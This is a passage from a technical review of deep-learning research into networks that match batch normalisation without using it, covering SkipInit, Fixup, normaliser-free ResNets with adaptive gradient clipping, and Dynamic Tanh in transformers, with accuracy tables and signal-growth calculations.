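| Distance from the first example to the boundary | 1 | 0.45 |

The uniform-margin classifier halves the length of the path between the examples, as expected under the trajectory account, but it more than doubles the worst-case sensitivity. A disturbance less than half as large can change the first example's class. Trained image classifiers with batch normalisation are also often easier to attack, but a linear example can't show that the reason is the same.

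Cao and colleagues extend the theorem to two-layer linear convolutional networks with a single filter, where the margins become equal across the patches of each image. They give two learning problems in which such a classifier outperforms the maximum-margin one. Neither theorem covers networks with nonlinear functions between layers.

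## Networks that match batch normalisation without using it

Some networks without batch normalisation are about as accurate as networks with it. To match that accuracy, researchers had to reproduce some of the layer's effects by other means, and the replacements they needed are evidence of which effects matter. Most of this work concerns residual networks, whose blocks compute x + f(x), where f is the branch of weight layers beside the skip connection.

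### How signals grow in a residual network

De and Smith calculated how the variance of the signals changes with depth at He initialisation. The branch's random weights make its output uncorrelated with x, so the variances add:

Var(x + f(x)) = Var(x) + Var(f(x))

Without normalisation, the branch's output has the same variance as its input, so the variance doubles at every block. With a normalisation layer at the start of the branch, the branch's output has a variance of about 1 however large x is, so each block adds only about 1 to the variance. The table compares the variance in the two cases after 50 blocks, starting from 1.

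| | Branches not normalised | Branches normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the signals | about 10¹⁵ | about 51 |
| Share of the last block's output variance that comes from its branch | 50% | 2% |
| Length of a path relative to the input | about 34 million | about 16 |

The path lengths come from a rough calculation for wide ReLU networks with fixed statistics, not from the paper. Given a short step, an unnormalised branch produces another of about the same length at right angles to it, so each block lengthens the step by a factor of √2. A normalised branch first divides by a σ of about 0.83√ℓ in block ℓ, so later blocks add less length.

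At the start of training, batch normalisation lengthens paths in a plain chain of layers but prevents most of the lengthening in a residual network, which has skip connections. This supports Raghu and colleagues' account, although the lengthening it prevents is purely magnification, since the signals in the unnormalised network also become 34 million times as large.

But stopping the growth is not enough to make very deep networks trainable. De and Smith divided the output of each unnormalised block by √2, which keeps the variance constant and, by the same rough calculation, keeps paths at about their original length. A 100-layer network reached only 88.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.7% for batch normalisation, and a 1,000-layer network didn't train. A normalised network with an extra normalisation layer on the skip path also didn't train at 1,000 layers.

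In both failed designs, the branch and the skip connection contribute equally to each block's output. In an ordinary normalised network, the later branches contribute very little, so most blocks start out close to the identity function. De and Smith conclude that this keeps the gradients well behaved.

### Starting the branches at zero

To test this explanation, De and Smith removed the normalisation layers and put a learned multiplier α at the end of each branch, so that a block computes x + α · f(x). They recommend starting α at zero, so that every block initially passes its input through unchanged and neither signals nor paths grow. Apart from weight decay, the first training step changes only the multipliers within the blocks, because the gradients of the branch's weights are proportional to α. Those weights begin to learn once α is no longer zero.

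This method, SkipInit, produced the very deep unnormalised networks that came within half a point of batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Starting α at 1/√d, where d is the number of blocks, worked about as well.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, arrived at a similar method by asking how much one training step changes the network's output. They show that the updates to different branches tend to push the output in the same direction. In a network with L branches, each branch should therefore contribute only about 1/L of the total change. Fixup sets the last layer of each branch to zero and multiplies the starting weights of the branch's other layers by

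L^(−1/(2m − 2))

where m is the number of weight layers in a branch. For 100 branches of two layers each, the factor is 0.1. Fixup also adds a few single-number biases and multipliers. With it, a 10,000-layer network matched batch normalisation's accuracy after one epoch at the same learning rate.

Neither method restrains the weights after the start of training. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of 50-layer networks. As an added regulariser, Zhang and colleagues used Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels, while De and Smith used dropout.

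| | Added regulariser | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Mixup | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Fixup | Mixup | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| Batch normalisation | Dropout | 75.0 | not reported |
| Fixup | Dropout | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| SkipInit | Dropout | 74.9 | 75.6 |

In the Mixup experiments, the network with Fixup alone fitted the training data better than the batch-normalised network but was four points less accurate on test images. A worse fit can't explain that gap, so it is good evidence that batch normalisation regularises. Adding Mixup closed most of the gap but improved the batch-normalised network by only 0.3 points.

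The size of the effect is much less certain. In De and Smith's experiments, the gap without dropout was only 0.2 points. They used a different version of the 50-layer network, a different training schedule and the best learning rate for each method, any of which could have affected the gap.

Mixup may also shorten paths. It trains the network at points on the straight line between two images, with target probabilities that move steadily from one label to the other. A network that fit these targets exactly would have the shortest possible path in its probabilities. The recovery with Mixup is therefore compatible with the trajectory account, but dropout is not as directly connected to paths between images.

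Controlling the start of training did not let networks without batch normalisation handle large batches as well as networks with it. With batches of 4,096 images, De and Smith's normalised network still reached 74.9% accuracy, while SkipInit fell to 70.8%, or 72.7% with dropout.

### Normaliser-free networks

Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, found another problem: after a ReLU, all images come to share a component. A unit passes this component on unless its weights average zero, which random weights almost never do. No layer subtracts it in an unnormalised network, and in one with 600 layers it grew larger than the differences between inputs.

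Their remedy, scaled weight standardisation, replaces the weights W of each unit with

g · (W − mean of W) / (√N · standard deviation of W)

where N is the number of inputs to the unit and g is a constant that depends on the nonlinear function. The network applies this formula throughout training. Subtracting the mean removes the shared component, and dividing by the standard deviation fixes the size of the weights, although the final networks also have a learned scale for each unit.

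The networks also divide each branch's input by its predicted standard deviation and multiply the branch's output by 0.2. Each block then adds 0.04 to the variance, so 50 blocks in a row would raise it from 1 to 3. Each branch also has a learned multiplier that starts at zero, as in SkipInit.

The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of 288-layer networks with and without two regularisers, dropout and stochastic depth. Stochastic depth switches off whole branches at random during training.

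| | Without regularisers | With regularisers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixup | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| SkipInit | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Normaliser-free network | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 78.8 | 79.5 |

Without the regularisers, normaliser-free networks had higher training accuracy than normalised ones but lower test accuracy, the same pattern as with Fixup. Adding the regularisers closed the gap in test accuracy at 288 layers. But the method didn't work as well for every architecture. A normaliser-free version of EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, was 3.2 points less accurate than the original.

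These networks still did worse than normalised ones with batches of 4,096 or more. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, solved this with adaptive gradient clipping. If G is the gradient for one unit's weights W, the method checks whether ‖G‖/‖W‖ exceeds a limit λ, and if so replaces G with

λ · (‖W‖/‖G‖) · G

With λ = 0.01, for example, clipping shrinks a gradient of norm 0.5 to 0.02 if the weights have norm 2. At a learning rate of 1.6, and without momentum, each step can change a unit's weights by at most 1.6% of their norm. Clipping allowed stable training with batches of 4,096 and with strong data augmentation.

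The complete recipe replaces four effects of batch normalisation that Brock and colleagues list from earlier research.

| Effect of batch normalisation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Keeps branches small at the start of training | Fixed scaling of each branch and a multiplier starting at zero |
| Removes the component that all images share | Scaled weight standardisation |
| Permits large learning rates and large batches | Adaptive gradient clipping |
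| Regularises | Dropout, stochastic depth and strong data augmentation |

Brock and colleagues' largest network reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, then the best result without extra training data. For a more direct comparison, they trained four of their architectures both with and without batch normalisation. The versions without it were between 0 and 0.3 points more accurate. The second smallest, for example, scored 84.7% without batch normalisation and 84.4% with it. The match is close, but they had designed the architectures and the training recipe for networks without normalisation.

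Brock and colleagues report that the networks tended to overfit dramatically without the regularisers. Three kinds of augmentation raised the accuracy of the second smallest network from 82.2% to 84.7%.

With much more data, the regularising effect of batch normalisation seems to become unnecessary. Brock and colleagues trained residual networks on 300 million labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The versions without batch normalisation did better at all four depths, typically by about one percentage point. A 50-layer network reached 79.5% without batch normalisation and 78.1% with it. Brock and colleagues suggest that with so much data, regularisation can do harm by preventing the network from using its full capacity.

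### Transformers without layer normalisation

Recent work on removing normalisation mostly concerns transformers, which use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes a mean and variance for each token (a word fragment or a patch of an image) across its channels, so results about replacing it don't automatically apply to batch normalisation.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers often acts like an S-shaped function. It rescales about 99% of values almost linearly and squashes the extreme ones. They replaced each layer with Dynamic Tanh, which acts on every value separately:

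y = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α is one learned number for the whole layer, while γ and β are learned for each channel, as in batch normalisation.

The replacement matched layer normalisation in a range of tasks. On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 82.5% accuracy with the replacement and 82.3% with layer normalisation. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses layer normalisation, reached 83.7% with either. In language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which use a variant of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, average scores on 15 tasks were the same to three decimal places.

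Dynamic Tanh was a poor substitute for batch normalisation. Swapping it in without changing the training settings lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 68.9% and that of a VGG-19 from 72.7% to 71.0%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be because these networks have a normalisation layer for every weight layer, whereas transformers have fewer per weight layer.

Dynamic Tanh multiplies the length of a short step in one channel by at most γα, and by much less where the values are extreme. In two layers of a vision transformer, Zhu and colleagues found that α stayed close to 1/σ throughout training, where σ is the standard deviation of the incoming signals. For ordinary values, the stretch factor is therefore about γ/σ, the same as in a normalisation layer with fixed statistics. α first fell and then rose, so the spread of the signals grew early in training and shrank later.

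The bound on extreme values was essential. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh but kept α, the vision transformer reached 61.0% accuracy before training diverged. They also tested Fixup and SkipInit, which control only the start of training. After a search for the best learning rate, Fixup reached 77.2% and SkipInit 74.1%, whereas a method that controls the spectral norm of the weights throughout training reached 82.5%, and Dynamic Tanh 82.8%. Control throughout training seems to have been necessary in this transformer. Fixup and SkipInit also needed much lower learning rates to avoid divergence, which may explain their lower accuracy.

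Other work has refined the function. In layer normalisation, an extreme value raises the standard deviation that the layer divides by, which limits the value's size after normalisation. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives an alternative to tanh that reproduces this effect more closely. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with erf, another S-shaped function, and adds a learned shift. It reports better results than layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh in image, speech and DNA tasks, and attributes them largely to better generalisation rather than a better fit to the training data. *LENS* (2026) proposes learned replacements for both layer normalisation and softmax, the function that turns a transformer's attention scores into weights.

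### Growth at the start and growth during training

In residual image classifiers, keeping the branches small at the start of training limits growth and makes the networks trainable again. This doesn't always restore test accuracy, but adding a regulariser can close much or all of the gap. Raghu and colleagues' account concerns growth later in training, which Fixup and SkipInit do nothing to prevent. Yet with dropout, both were more accurate than De and Smith's 50-layer normalised network, which was trained without dropout. Such networks can therefore generalise well without a dedicated layer that continuously controls trajectory length.

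The regularisers could still have shortened trajectories indirectly. Dauphin and Cubuk found that limiting the size of the final features was also enough to match batch normalisation on ImageNet. Dropout, Mixup and a feature penalty may all reduce the same kind of growth, or they may improve generalisation for different reasons.

The results for 288-layer networks fit the trajectory account somewhat better. Even with regularisers, Fixup and SkipInit remained about a point behind normaliser-free networks, which restrain their weights throughout training. But this restraint may not explain the gap, because scaled weight standardisation also removes the shared component and allowed twice the learning rate.

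Scaled weight standardisation does not make paths shorter inside the branches either. For ReLUs, g is 1.71, which gives a scaled weight variance of 2.93 instead of the 2 of He initialisation. Before training, each such layer in a wide network lengthens a path by a factor of about √(2.93/2), or 1.21. This is the same factor as in a plain chain of layers with batch normalisation, so Brock and colleagues had to reproduce the stretching to match the normalised signals.

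None of these studies measured trajectory length during training. De and Smith measured the variance of signals before training, and so did Brock and colleagues in their plots of signals by depth. Zhu and colleagues followed the spread of signals during training, but in only two layers of a transformer.

The nearest observation in an image classifier comes from 288-layer normaliser-free networks, where two of five runs collapsed during training without an added regulariser. Brock and colleagues found that the outputs had exploded although the weights were not especially large. The singular values of the weight matrices had become very uneven, which can give a network a large Lipschitz constant. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but reduced test accuracy. Adding dropout and stochastic depth prevented the collapse at the original learning rate, but Brock and colleagues leave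 open why.
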